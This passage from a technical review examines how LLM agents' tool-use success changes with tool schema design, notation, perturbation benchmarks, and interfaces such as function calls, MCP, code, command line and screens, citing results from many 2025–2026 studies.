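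A transaction also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. The average task needs 2.8 native calls with 2.4 arguments each. A transaction replaces each native call with a call to begin, one for each argument and a call to commit, so the task needs about 4.4 times as many calls. If an agent made independent errors at a constant rate per call and never recovered from one, a native success rate *s* would fall to about *s*<sup>4.4</sup>. For Qwen3-4B that gives 0.77<sup>4.4</sup> ≈ 0.32, close to its real score of 28%. For Qwen3.5-27B it gives 0.84<sup>4.4</sup> ≈ 0.46, far below its real score. The calculation is crude, because setting one field is easier than writing a complete call and agents can retry. Still, a weak model could lose most of its success just because the procedure is longer, even if its form posed no special difficulty.

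Each of the two closed models' scores also varied by 32 points across equivalent schemas. Both models did worst on the variants that merge tools by class or add a prefix to every name. These variants also show the model all 168 operations at once, while the native schema shows only the 13 to 18 in the relevant domain. Liu and colleagues separated these effects on Qwen3-4B, whose score fell from 77% to 71% on the full catalog with ordinary names and to 70% with prefixed names, so the larger catalog caused nearly all of the loss. If this is also true of the closed models, much of their 32-point variation comes from choosing among more tools, and the change of description contributes less.

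### The same rewrites on public benchmarks

To test whether these effects occur outside their simulated domains, Liu and colleagues put a program between the model and four public benchmarks. The program showed the model a rewritten schema and translated its calls back into the original tools. The benchmarks were τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service test in *τ-bench*; *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, which tests whether models make the right function calls in a wide range of settings; AutomationBench, which uses tools from the automation service Zapier; and MCP-Atlas, which uses MCP servers. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B, with changes in points from the native score.

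| Schema | τ²-bench retail | BFCL | AutomationBench | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native score | 47 | 73 | 53 | 54 |
| Fully merged | −30 | −67 | −44 | −26 |
| Merged by class | −10 | −41 | −29 | −40 |
| Fully split | +3 | −1 | −7 | −6 |
| Nested arguments | +3 | −4 | −1 | −9 |
| Reordered arguments | −5 | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| No descriptions | +5 | −23 | −11 | −7 |
| Transaction | −10 | −3 | −4 | +1 |
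| Schema discovery | −1 | +2 | −5 | −9 |

Merging was again the most damaging change, and nesting or reordering the arguments again had little effect. Removing descriptions hurt performance on BFCL, where agents need the descriptions to understand the tools. A second τ²-bench test, set at an airline, had only 50 tasks and a standard error of 6 to 7 points, so it could not distinguish most of the variants.

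The losses from merging are surprisingly large for this model, which lost only 1 point when Liu and colleagues merged the tools in their simulated domains. One likely reason is that the program in the public runs silently dropped any call that broke the rewritten schema, whereas the simulated environment explained the error and let the model try again. The tasks also differ, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from the missing feedback. Since agents in ordinary use usually see their errors, the table probably overstates what they would lose. Smaller models also did worse. Qwen3-4B solved 33% of the BFCL tasks with the native schema and 3% or fewer with full merging, merging by class or schema discovery.

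### Notation, and who marks the answers

Version 4 of BFCL covers format sensitivity, along with web search and memory, according to *BFCL-v4*, part of the documentation for EvalScope, a software package for testing models. The leaderboard reports format sensitivity separately and leaves it out of the overall score.

*Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) used BFCL and three other benchmarks to test five configurations of open-weight models on the same tools presented in notations other than JSON. TOON replaces JSON's brackets and quotation marks with indentation and tables, and TRON describes a repeated structure once and then refers back to it. Both aim to save tokens, the units of text that models process and customers pay for. When the schemas and results changed notation but the models still wrote their calls in JSON, the effect of TRON, averaged over the four benchmarks, ranged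 from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 14. Some effects on individual benchmarks were larger. Mistral-Small-24B fell from 89% to 53% on one part of BFCL when it had to read TOON, yet it gained 13 points from TOON on a benchmark of MCP tools. When the models also had to write their calls in TOON, most of them had trouble making several calls at once.

*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026) found a smaller effect in agents that look up information in files. Accuracy was 75.4% with YAML files, 74.9% with Markdown and 72.3% with both JSON and TOON, and the differences were not statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 each varied by about 5 points or less between their best and worst formats, while the open models varied by 10 to 20 points. The study tested reading data, which may be easier than reading a schema and writing a call that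 conforms to it.

Some apparent sensitivity to format comes from how answers are scored. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) examined a BFCL setup in which models write their calls as JSON text. The standard scorer requires the key `name` before the function's name and marks a call wrong if the model writes `function` or `function_name` instead, even if the function and all the arguments are correct. In one comparison, a prompt meant to help a 14-billion-parameter model led it to write `function_name` more often. Of the 48 answers that got worse under the standard scorer, 35 were correct under a scorer that accepted either key. A strict scorer is reasonable if the software that runs the calls is equally strict. Otherwise, the score can fall without any change in the model's choice of tool or arguments.

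### When the information is missing or wrong

Two benchmarks from 2026 change much more than the schema. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven models on 15,456 cases with one tool call each. They sampled 16 tools from a set of 40 they had written themselves, so every call has a fixed correct result. They made 14 types of change, at three levels of severity, to the user's request or to the tool's interface, output or running conditions. The table gives the percentage of cases each model completed.

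| Model | Unchanged | Interface | Request | Output | Running conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.0 | 92.6 | 80.9 | 51.2 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4 | 85.6 | 78.1 | 50.3 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 100.0 | 93.1 | 80.2 | 38.0 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 90.0 | 74.8 | 48.1 | 63.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.7 | 95.8 | 78.3 | 31.9 | 61.6 |
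| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 64.8 |

(DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not really improve when the interface changed. The unchanged score pools all four parts of the benchmark, and on the interface part alone it fell from 100% to 95.8%.)

The interface changes reduced success the least, leaving an average success rate of 91.8%. They renamed tools, made descriptions more abstract, or made neighbouring tools sound alike. Success was 93% with renamed tools, consistent with the small effect of renaming that Liu and colleagues found. When Zheng and colleagues added explicit aliases next to the altered names in a small follow-up, GPT-5.4 mini's correct answers rose from 21 to 30 out of 30.

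Changes to the tool's output were the most damaging, reducing average success to 45.5%. Success was lowest, at 14.2%, when parts of the output were missing. That figure reflects lost information as well as weak models, because many of these cases were hard or impossible for anyone. Zheng and colleagues asked a person whether the answer could still be recovered from the tool's output, and the person judged it at least partly recoverable in all 20 light cases, 14 of the 20 medium cases and 7 of the 20 heavy cases. The audit counts partly recoverable answers as recoverable, but a model gets no credit for a partial answer.

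Another type of output change, which comes closer to testing form alone, renames the keys in the output, reorders the fields or moves them to a different level, much as some of Liu and colleagues' operators do to schemas. Average success was only 46%. Agents may therefore depend more on the form of what a tool returns than on the form of its description. Liu and colleagues leave this possibility open because they did not vary how tools report their results. The figure again needs to be read with caution, because the model has to give back the expected result and some of the failures may be answers that had the right values but copied the new keys.

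*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on much longer tasks. It used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which has agents work across several software applications. Each change affected one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the description of the tools. The change removed needed information, added irrelevant material or introduced an error, giving twelve kinds of change in all. A second model checked that every altered task still had a solution. Where information was missing, the agent could often succeed only by asking the user for it.

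| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | Changed | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean | Changed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
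| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |

The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a loss of 26.4%. Each changed score is based on up to 300 runs, but each clean score is based on only 25. On Toolathlon, one task is worth 4 points, and GLM-5.2's loss of 55.6% is measured against a clean score of only four completed tasks.

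Xu and colleagues also tested whether more capable models are more robust, using the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general capability index. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average, but with ten models the relationship was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are only one point apart on the index, yet on APEX-Agents one lost 4.4% of its score and the other lost 46.6%. The models' ranking on one benchmark also barely predicted their ranking on the other.

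Most of these changes add, remove or falsify information, so the overall losses are weak evidence of how much success depends on the form of a description. Changes to the written procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents, and changes to the user's request did the most on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had failed only after a change. In 27 of them, it never mentioned that anything might be wrong. In 13, its first mistake was to accept a corrupted value and continue with it.

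A closer analysis of 67 changes to tool descriptions, using Hunyuan-3-High, gives more direct evidence of how agents use a schema. Adding a nonexistent tool lowered success by 4.3 percentage points, and removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. Replacing a tool's description with a false one, such as saying that a file-reading tool could read only certain types of file, lowered it by 21.1 points. The samples are small, and the 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four tasks out of 19. If the difference is real, this agent failed because it read and trusted the false description instead of calling the tool out of habit.

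## When an agent fails with unfamiliar tools, is the skill missing or only its expression?

Suppose the bottle shop merges its tools into a single `orders` tool. One agent works out that B-17 should become B-23 but calls `change_order_item` as if it were still a separate tool, and the shop rejects the call. Another calls `orders` in the correct format but swaps the wrong item. Both fail the task, but the first agent chose the right action and only got the format of the call wrong.

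The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction in 1965 between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. It argues that language model researchers guard almost exclusively against the first kind of mistake, crediting a model with competence it lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the second, overlooking competence a model has. A model may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format, yet show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

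To test whether an agent lacks a skill or only fails to express it, a researcher can relax the required format or help the agent meet it, without revealing what to do. If the agent then succeeds, it already had the skill. If it still fails, the skill may be missing, or the help may have been the wrong kind.

### Carrying out the rejected calls

Liu and colleagues also tested how many failures were only a matter of form. They ran the tests with a program that translated calls in the wrong form into the original actions and carried them out instead of rejecting them. The table shows how many points each model lost when all the tools in a domain were merged into one tool, in the flat form, and how many it regained with this program.

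| Model | Lost in the merge | Regained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70 | 69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79 | 2 or less |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 2 or less |

For the two Qwen3 models, nearly the whole loss was a failure of expression. They kept calling tools by their original names, which the merged schema still lists as values of `operation`. Failures of expression also explained almost all of Llama-3.1-8B's loss when one tool was split into several, each covering a different numeric range. On schemas that combined several rewrites, they explained 5 to 19 points of the loss for most of the older models.

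The newer Qwen3.5 models regained almost nothing, mainly because they had lost so little. The large losses they did have came from the nested merge, where missing information is a more likely cause than habit. Gemma-4-12B is harder to explain because it lost everything and regained almost nothing. It typically kept retrying or asking for clarification until it ran out of turns.

The lenient rule sometimes lowered scores. Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points lower under it when the tools were merged by class. A call in the wrong form can also have the wrong content, and a rejection gives the agent a chance to correct it before the call changes anything.

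### One sentence of instruction

Liu and colleagues also tried helping the model get the form right. In one set of runs, they added a sentence to the prompt describing the schema's calling convention. In another, they forced the model to begin with a valid tool call by using constrained decoding, which blocks any output that would break a required format. The table shows the effects in points on Qwen3-4B, which completed 77% of the tasks with the native schema.

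| Schema | Without help | Instruction | Forced first call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully merged | 36% | +28 | +29 |
| Schema discovery | 7% | +45 | +2 |
| Transaction | 28% | +6 | −11 |
| Reference resolution | 77% | +3 | +7 |
| Merged by class | 66% | +1 | −2 |
| Six others | 70–78% | 0 to +1 | −4 to +1 |

Either kind of help recovered about 70% of what Qwen3-4B had lost in the full merge, which agrees with the results of the lenient rule. An extra sentence doesn't raise scores in general, because the sentences for most other schemas had almost no effect. However, there was little to recover for many of those schemas.

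For schema discovery, the instruction told the agent to request the list of operations and arguments first and not to guess. Forcing a valid first call didn't help much, probably because the tool accepts any arguments, so a guess is also valid. Qwen3-4B could follow the procedure but often didn't unless told to, like the people who used Gick and Holyoak's fortress story only after a hint. The same instruction added about 45 points for some other models and almost nothing for the rest.

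The sentence for transactions explained the whole procedure, including the need to copy the identifier exactly, but Qwen3-4B still completed only about a third of the tasks. Other models gained at most 10 points from that sentence. Not knowing the convention was therefore a small part of the problem.

Forcing the first call raised Gemma-4-12B from 0% to 50% on the fully merged schema. The lenient rule had missed this ability because it has nothing to translate when an agent never makes an intelligible call. A test of expression can therefore miss a skill that another test reveals.

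### Names the model would have chosen

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, changed the tools to suit the model. Small models often call plausible tools that don't exist, such as `swap_item` when the shop offers `change_order_item`. The proposed remedy, PA-Tool, shows the model the description of each tool or argument and has it suggest 32 names. It then scores each suggestion *s*<sub>i</sub> by its "peakedness":

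φ(*s*<sub>i</sub>) = number of other suggestions *s*<sub>j</sub> with *d*(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *s*<sub>j</sub>) ≤ 0.2 × *L*

Here *d* is the number of single-character edits that turn one name into the other, and *L* is the length of the longest suggestion. The method picks the name with the most close neighbours and leaves the descriptions unchanged, on the theory that a model produces small variations on names that were common in its training data.

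Lee and colleagues tested both the new names and RoTBench's own damaged versions of the original names on that benchmark. The table gives the percentage of 105 requests for which each model selected the right tool in a single turn.

| Model | Original | Slightly misspelled | Meaningless | Shuffled among tools | PA-Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4 | 13.3 | 11.4 | 21.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 47.6 | 55.2 |
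| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2 | 34.8 | 31.9 | 47.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 37.1 | 31.9 | 48.6 | 68.6 |

Slightly misspelling the tool names lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21 points, while giving each tool another tool's name lowered it by only 9.5. A model that chose by name alone should have done far worse with shuffled names. Lee and colleagues conclude that models benefit from plausible names even when the names belong to other tools. Another possible explanation is that the model often finds the right tool from its description but "corrects" the odd spelling when it writes the call, which would be purely a failure of expression. With the original names, restricting the output to valid names raised Qwen2.5-7B from 49.5% to 78.1%, so the written form clearly matters on this benchmark. But on another benchmark, the restriction lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy at recognizing that no tool was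 suitable from 83.6% to 60.9%.

The same Llama-3.1-8B lost at most 3 points when Liu and colleagues gave tools names like `fn_1748c5`. Their environment reports a miswritten name and lets the agent try again, whereas the RoTBench figures are based on a single answer. That difference may explain much of the gap between the results, though the tools and prompts differ too.

PA-Tool also cut Llama-3.1-8B's calls to nonexistent tools by 80% on MetaTool, a larger test of tool selection. Some of the benefit probably comes from clearer names, not more familiar ones. For example, `Figlet`, which turns text into lettering made of characters, became `ascii_converter`. Three people with software development experience compared the old and new names of 199 tools. They preferred the new name in about half of their answers and the old one in about a tenth. When two other people renamed the tools by hand,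 Llama-3.1-8B's score at telling similar tools apart rose from 61.5% to 69.3%, close to the 70.4% it reached with PA-Tool.

The gains shrink in longer tasks. On the retail part of *τ-bench*, Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate rose only from 9.7% to 11.1%, so names were a minor obstacle there. Larger models also tended to gain less. On RoTBench, GPT-4.1 mini improved from 79.1% to 82.9%, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 75.2% to 74.3%.

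### Letting the agent look around first

Some failures come from not knowing how an environment behaves. In *Grounded Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of an unfamiliar travel website. An agent may look for a "Search" button when the button is labelled "Go", which they call a syntactic mismatch. It may also expect the button to show flights when it opens a calendar, which they call a semantic mismatch.

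For the first problem, Chen and colleagues add a small vector δ to the model's last layer of internal values, *H*, just before it converts them into scores for the next token:

scores = (*H* + δ)*W*<sup>T</sup>

*W* is the model's fixed output matrix. At each step, the method adjusts δ to make the text already on the page more predictable, which also makes words like "Go" more likely in the agent's next action. With this change, Qwen2.5-14B improved by only 1 to 4 points on the benchmarks tested.

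To address the second problem, an agent explores before it receives any task. On each website in WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on sites built to resemble real ones, the agent made ten visits of up to 30 steps, each as a different imaginary user. One model turned what happened into rules such as "clicking Go opens a calendar", and another removed the trivial ones. With the remaining rules in its prompt, GPT-4.1's score rose from 55.5% to 64% on BFCL, and from 2% to 23% (about one task to eleven out of 48) on WebArena tasks that involved several sites.

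Chen and colleagues report that overall success on WebArena rose from 30% to 35%, but their results for the individual sites, weighted by the number of tasks, imply a smaller rise, from about 34% to 35%. Success fell by 3 or 4 points on three of the five sites, perhaps because the extra text distracted the agent where the site behaved as expected.

A weaker model's own exploration helped it about as much as a stronger model's. GPT-4o mini rose from 12% to 18% with rules collected by GPT-4.1, and to 19% with rules it collected itself. These agents could learn what they were missing, which is closer to the transfer that Bransford and Schwartz wanted to measure. But they needed new facts, so their gains are weaker evidence of a hidden skill than the gains from a sentence about notation.

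*Environment Maps* (Feng, Sharma and Maamari, 2026) used a program to convert 179 recordings of people using the WebArena sites into maps that listed each site's pages, the actions available on them, common procedures and the meaning of local terms. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 14.2% of the tasks with no help, 23.3% with the raw recordings and 28.2% with both the recordings and the maps. On tasks that nobody had recorded, the maps raised success from 12.6% to 26.9%, so the agent wasn't just copying solutions.

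It is hard to say how much of this gain came from knowing the sites. Agents with only the raw recordings completed about 74 more tasks than agents with no help, but they opened files in only 3.2% of the tasks, or about 26, so reading the recordings can hardly explain most of that improvement. The further gain from the maps is easier to credit to their content, since agents with maps consulted files in 92% of the tasks. However, these agents completed none of the 48 tasks that involved several sites.

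### Losing track between calls

*PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with large sets of tools, counts formatting failures separately from planning failures. The planning failures include runs in which the agent never obtains any value it needs for the answer, and runs in which it makes some progress, then takes a useless step and never progresses again. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also distinguishes planning (deciding on the steps) from execution (carrying them out), and argues that researchers have mistaken execution failures for planning failures.

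For Qwen3-4B, transactions are mainly a problem of execution. Liu and colleagues tested the procedure on short instructions that each required one operation, and the model completed 97% of them without a rejection. If the procedure caused independent errors at that rate over the 2.8 operations of an average task, and the model otherwise did as well as with the native schema, it would complete about 0.77 × 0.97<sup>2.8</sup>, or 71%, of the full tasks. It completed 28%. The model can therefore usually handle the extra calls for a single operation, but has trouble managing several operations at once. Typically, it used a transaction it had never opened, committed one too early or twice, or never committed it at all. Since the instruction had already given it the plan, these look like failures to keep track of what it had done. The pattern was different for the three Qwen2.5 models, which almost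 never got through the short test without a rejection, even though the largest completed 77% of the full tasks.

On tasks modeled on the newer version of *τ-bench*, Qwen3-4B's success fell even more, by 86 points, when it had to find something through a chain of three lookups instead of one combined lookup. Moving a policy rule from the prompt to the description of the tool it governed made no difference. In the chained lookups, the agent may have failed to recognize that it needed the chain, or lost a value along the way. Writing the three steps into its prompt would help to distinguish these explanations.

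Schema discovery falls somewhere between expression and planning. Six of the seven older models usually followed the discovery procedure on single operations but failed most of the full tasks. A reminder recovered most of the performance Qwen3-4B had lost, so that model mainly needed prompting to take a step it already knew.

### Is a skill that needs help really a skill?

One could object that an agent that needs all this help doesn't fully have the skill. Working from an unfamiliar schema is part of tool competence, and choosing the right bottle doesn't help a customer whose order stays unchanged. The results with the fully merged schema give this objection some support. The environment explained each error but still had to reject 66% of Qwen3-4B's calls, which suggests that the model lacked more than the notation.

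Saying that the agent can't exchange a bottle would be just as misleading. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites Harding and Sharadin's complaint that evaluators often ignore the difference between performance and competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that people in experiments may get instructions and practice trials while models get neither. If one sentence is enough to make the agent succeed, it must already have been able to do most of the work.

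Evidence from inside a model is harder to interpret. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six models to predict whether a question required a tool. The classifiers scored between 0.89 and 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the models often failed to act accordingly. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. But a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so this is weaker evidence of a skill than a change in what the agent does.

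Whether to count success achieved with help depends on the purpose of the test. A company that can't change its tools or prompts should count every failure. A safety tester who wants to know what an agent could do with a more skilled user should try to remove the failures of expression first. In either case, it matters how much of the task the help performs. A sentence explaining notation leaves all the decisions to the agent, but a tool that combines three lookups does some of the work, so success with it is no evidence that the agent could have chained the lookups.

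## Does competence carry over between function calls, MCP, code, the command line and graphical screens?

In most of the experiments described so far, the agent acted by writing function calls in JSON. Many agents instead write programs, type commands into a terminal or click on a screen. These forms are harder to compare than two schemas, because changing the form often also changes the information the agent has and the actions it can take.

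### One order change in five forms

As a function call, the swap of the blue bottle for the red one looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "change_order_item",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "W1042", "old_item_id": "B-17", "new_item_id": "B-23"}
}
```

If the shop offers its tools through MCP, the harness first gets the list of tools with a `tools/list` request. To make the change, it then sends this message (some bookkeeping fields are missing here):

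```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "change_order_item",
    "arguments": {"order_id": "W1042", "old_item_id": "B-17", "new_item_id": "B-23"}
  }
}
```

An agent that acts through code writes a line such as:

```python
change_order_item(order_id="W1042", old_item_id="B-17", new_item_id="B-23")
```

At a command line, it might type:

```bash
shop orders change-item W1042 --old B-17 --new B-23
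```

On the shop's website, it has to produce a series of clicks and keystrokes:

```text
click (212, 88)      the search box
type  "W1042"        and press Enter
click (940, 310)     "Edit", beside the blue bottle
click (655, 402)     the colour menu
click (655, 470)     "Red"
click (1010, 720)    "Save"
```

With function calls, MCP and code, the model usually has a description of the tool in its context and copies the names from it. With code, a script can also save the result of one call, use it in the next and repeat a change for forty orders before the model has to respond again.

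At a command line, an agent often has no description of the tool. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* that an agent using a terminal relies on what the model learned in training about programs such as `git`. The `shop` command is invented, so an agent would have to read its help text before using it.

On a screen, the agent has to find each control, give its position and check the new screenshot. But it doesn't need the numbers B-17 and B-23, because the page shows a blue bottle and a menu of colours. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the choice between screens and APIs, the interfaces that programs use, as a trade-off. An API call has an explicit meaning, but a screen gives access to software that has no integration.

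### What MCP settles and what it leaves open

*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) explains that MCP standardizes how a program finds and calls tools. In a harness like Codex, the model still sees only ordinary function calls.

The steps a model must follow to use the same server can differ between harnesses. Alier Forment and colleagues connected five harnesses to GitHub's official MCP server, which has 44 tools. Four put all 44 descriptions in every request. The fifth, Hermes, offered one tool for looking up descriptions and another for calling a tool by name. A model in Hermes therefore has to look up its tools before calling them, which most of the older models in Liu and colleagues' tests did badly.

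MCP also limits agents to the operations that the server's author chose to include. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) tested four models on 729 tasks in three business systems. With publicly available MCP servers, the agents completed 33% to 39% of the tasks, compared with 69% to 80% in a browser and 73% to 79% in a terminal. In one run, the MCP agent found the iPad it was supposed to order but had no tool for placing the order, so it filed a support ticket.

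The server for ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests, had 83 specialized tools, and agents completed only 12% to 19% of the tasks. The server for ERPNext, a business management system, had seven general tools, and agents completed at least 56%, so more tools did not mean better coverage. When Bechard and colleagues tried a single general tool that could make any API call, most of the gap between MCP and the terminal disappeared. The gap therefore came mainly from what the tools allowed agents to do, and is little evidence of how well the models handle MCP.

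MCP also does not guarantee that a field does what its name suggests. In ERPNext, setting `so_required` to 1 allows invoices without a sales order, the opposite of what the name implies. A server could list that field with the correct name and type, comply fully with MCP, and still mislead an agent.

### Code, JSON and plain language

Wang and colleagues made an influential case for code in CodeAct (2024). *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that code raised success by up to 20% on tasks that needed several tools and cut turns by 30%. Code can also call MCP tools, and *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) cites reports from Anthropic and the internet company Cloudflare that this saves many tokens.

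Patel and colleagues ran 14 models on 309 tasks from version 4 of BFCL, giving them the same functions either as JSON schemas or as Python functions to call from a script. Eleven models did at least as well with code as with JSON. The five Claude models gained 0 to 6.5 points, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 or 5 points, so many of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

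The other three models lost 20 to 27 points, with GPT-4o falling from 82% to 55%. These models often wrote a backslash and the letter *n* where the script needed a real line break, so Python rejected any script longer than one line. This is clearly a formatting failure, and a harness that repaired the line breaks would probably recover much of the loss.

Patel and colleagues attribute the difference to the age of the models, but age doesn't fully explain it. One of the three, GPT-5.4 mini, came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which did at least as well with code as with JSON.

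The experiment was also artificial in that its Python functions returned only their own arguments. When one call depended on another, the model had to work out the intermediate value itself, whereas a script in a real shop would use whatever `get_order` returned. The advantage of code for large batches is easier to interpret. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out JSON calls when a task needed more than about 70 at once, but it could still make all 100 calls with a script.

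Plain language gives the model even more freedom than code. In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) compared structured calls with a format in which the model writes its thoughts and then "YES" or "NO" beside the name of each tool. Over 6,400 trials with ten models, the plain-language format raised accuracy from 69.1% to 87.5%. Open-weight models gained 26 points on average and closed models 11.

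Some of that gain may not come from dropping JSON. The new format also told the model to think first and made it consider every tool separately, and a JSON format could require both. None of the tools took arguments. For example, the experiment tested whether a model could recognize that a customer wanted to talk to a human, but the bottle swap also requires an order number and two item numbers, which "YES" can't supply.

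### Structured calls against typed commands

Shi and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of MCP with the command line. They defined one set of actions for each of three simulated environments: household chores in ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop and school science experiments in ScienceWorld. The agent saw the actions either as MCP tools or as commands. A program translated both into the same internal action and ran it with the same code, so the agent could do exactly the same things either way. The table shows the score with MCP minus the score with commands, in points.

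| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −3.0 | +5.8 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9.7 | −2.7 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | −36.6 | +4.9 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.5 | +4.1 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −3.8 | +0.5 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +10.5 | −1.2 | +2.8 |

Neither form was better overall. MCP scored higher in 8 of the 18 comparisons and lower in 10, and the median difference, regardless of direction, was about 4 points. The comparisons averaged about 111 pairs of runs, so many of the differences may be chance. The 36.6-point loss is too large to be chance, but Qwen3-14B did better with MCP on WebShop, so its difficulty came from the combination of this interface and this environment rather than a general weakness with MCP.

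Some effects of the interface are larger than the differences in final scores. Shi and colleagues also froze runs at particular moments and swapped parts of the interface. For Qwen3-32B in ALFWorld, changing only the form of the reply shifted the rate of unusable replies by 84 points, although its final scores differed by only 4.5 points. This may be partly because the agent could usually try again, and partly because these tests included mixtures that agents wouldn't normally encounter, such as an MCP tool list with a command-line reply.

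Shi and colleagues built a controller called DART to separate choosing an action from expressing it. After certain errors, the model states the action in a neutral form, then writes it as a call or command. If that attempt fails, DART lets the model correct the wording but not the action. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved in all three environments, by 1 to 7 points with commands and 4 to 9 with MCP. But the conditions for the correction step arose only four times, so it can't account for most of the gains. Stating the action separately may also have helped the model choose better actions.

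On a real task, interfaces again differ in the information they make available. Alier Forment and colleagues had agents find an issue on GitHub, edit a file, open a pull request and count some files, using either the MCP server or the standard `gh` command. Three of 19 runs failed in each condition. In 13 pairs of successful runs with the same model and harness, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the `gh` run, with a median of 0.93. The models had seen `gh` in training, so these results may not apply to a company's private commands. Agents frequently ignored the interface they had been told to use, so the researchers had to withhold the `gh` credentials from the MCP agents.

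### Programs against screens

Agents used to struggle with graphical screens. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* reports that the best agent in the original *OSWorld* study completed less than 12.2% of the benchmark's 369 computer tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. In *Programming with Pixels*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) found that agents in a code editor did significantly better when they could call its tools directly than when they had to click on them.

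By November 2026, the difference had become small in at least one controlled test. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built software for four visual tasks and gave a Gemini Flash model the same operations through either a text API or a screen.

| Task | API | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Find a place in a 3D building | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Find a place by talking to a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
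| Mark part of an object in a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Mark the described objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The researchers designed these screens for agents, so a crowded spreadsheet program might be harder to use. The model also had to interpret images in both versions. But the two interfaces offered the same operations, so this comparison is better evidence about the form of action than most comparisons that use ordinary software.

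In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much the available operations matter. They tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, both through the screen and through commands written for each application, with the same goals, starting states and final checks. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks through the screen and 24.3% through the commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 also completed about twice as many tasks through the screen.

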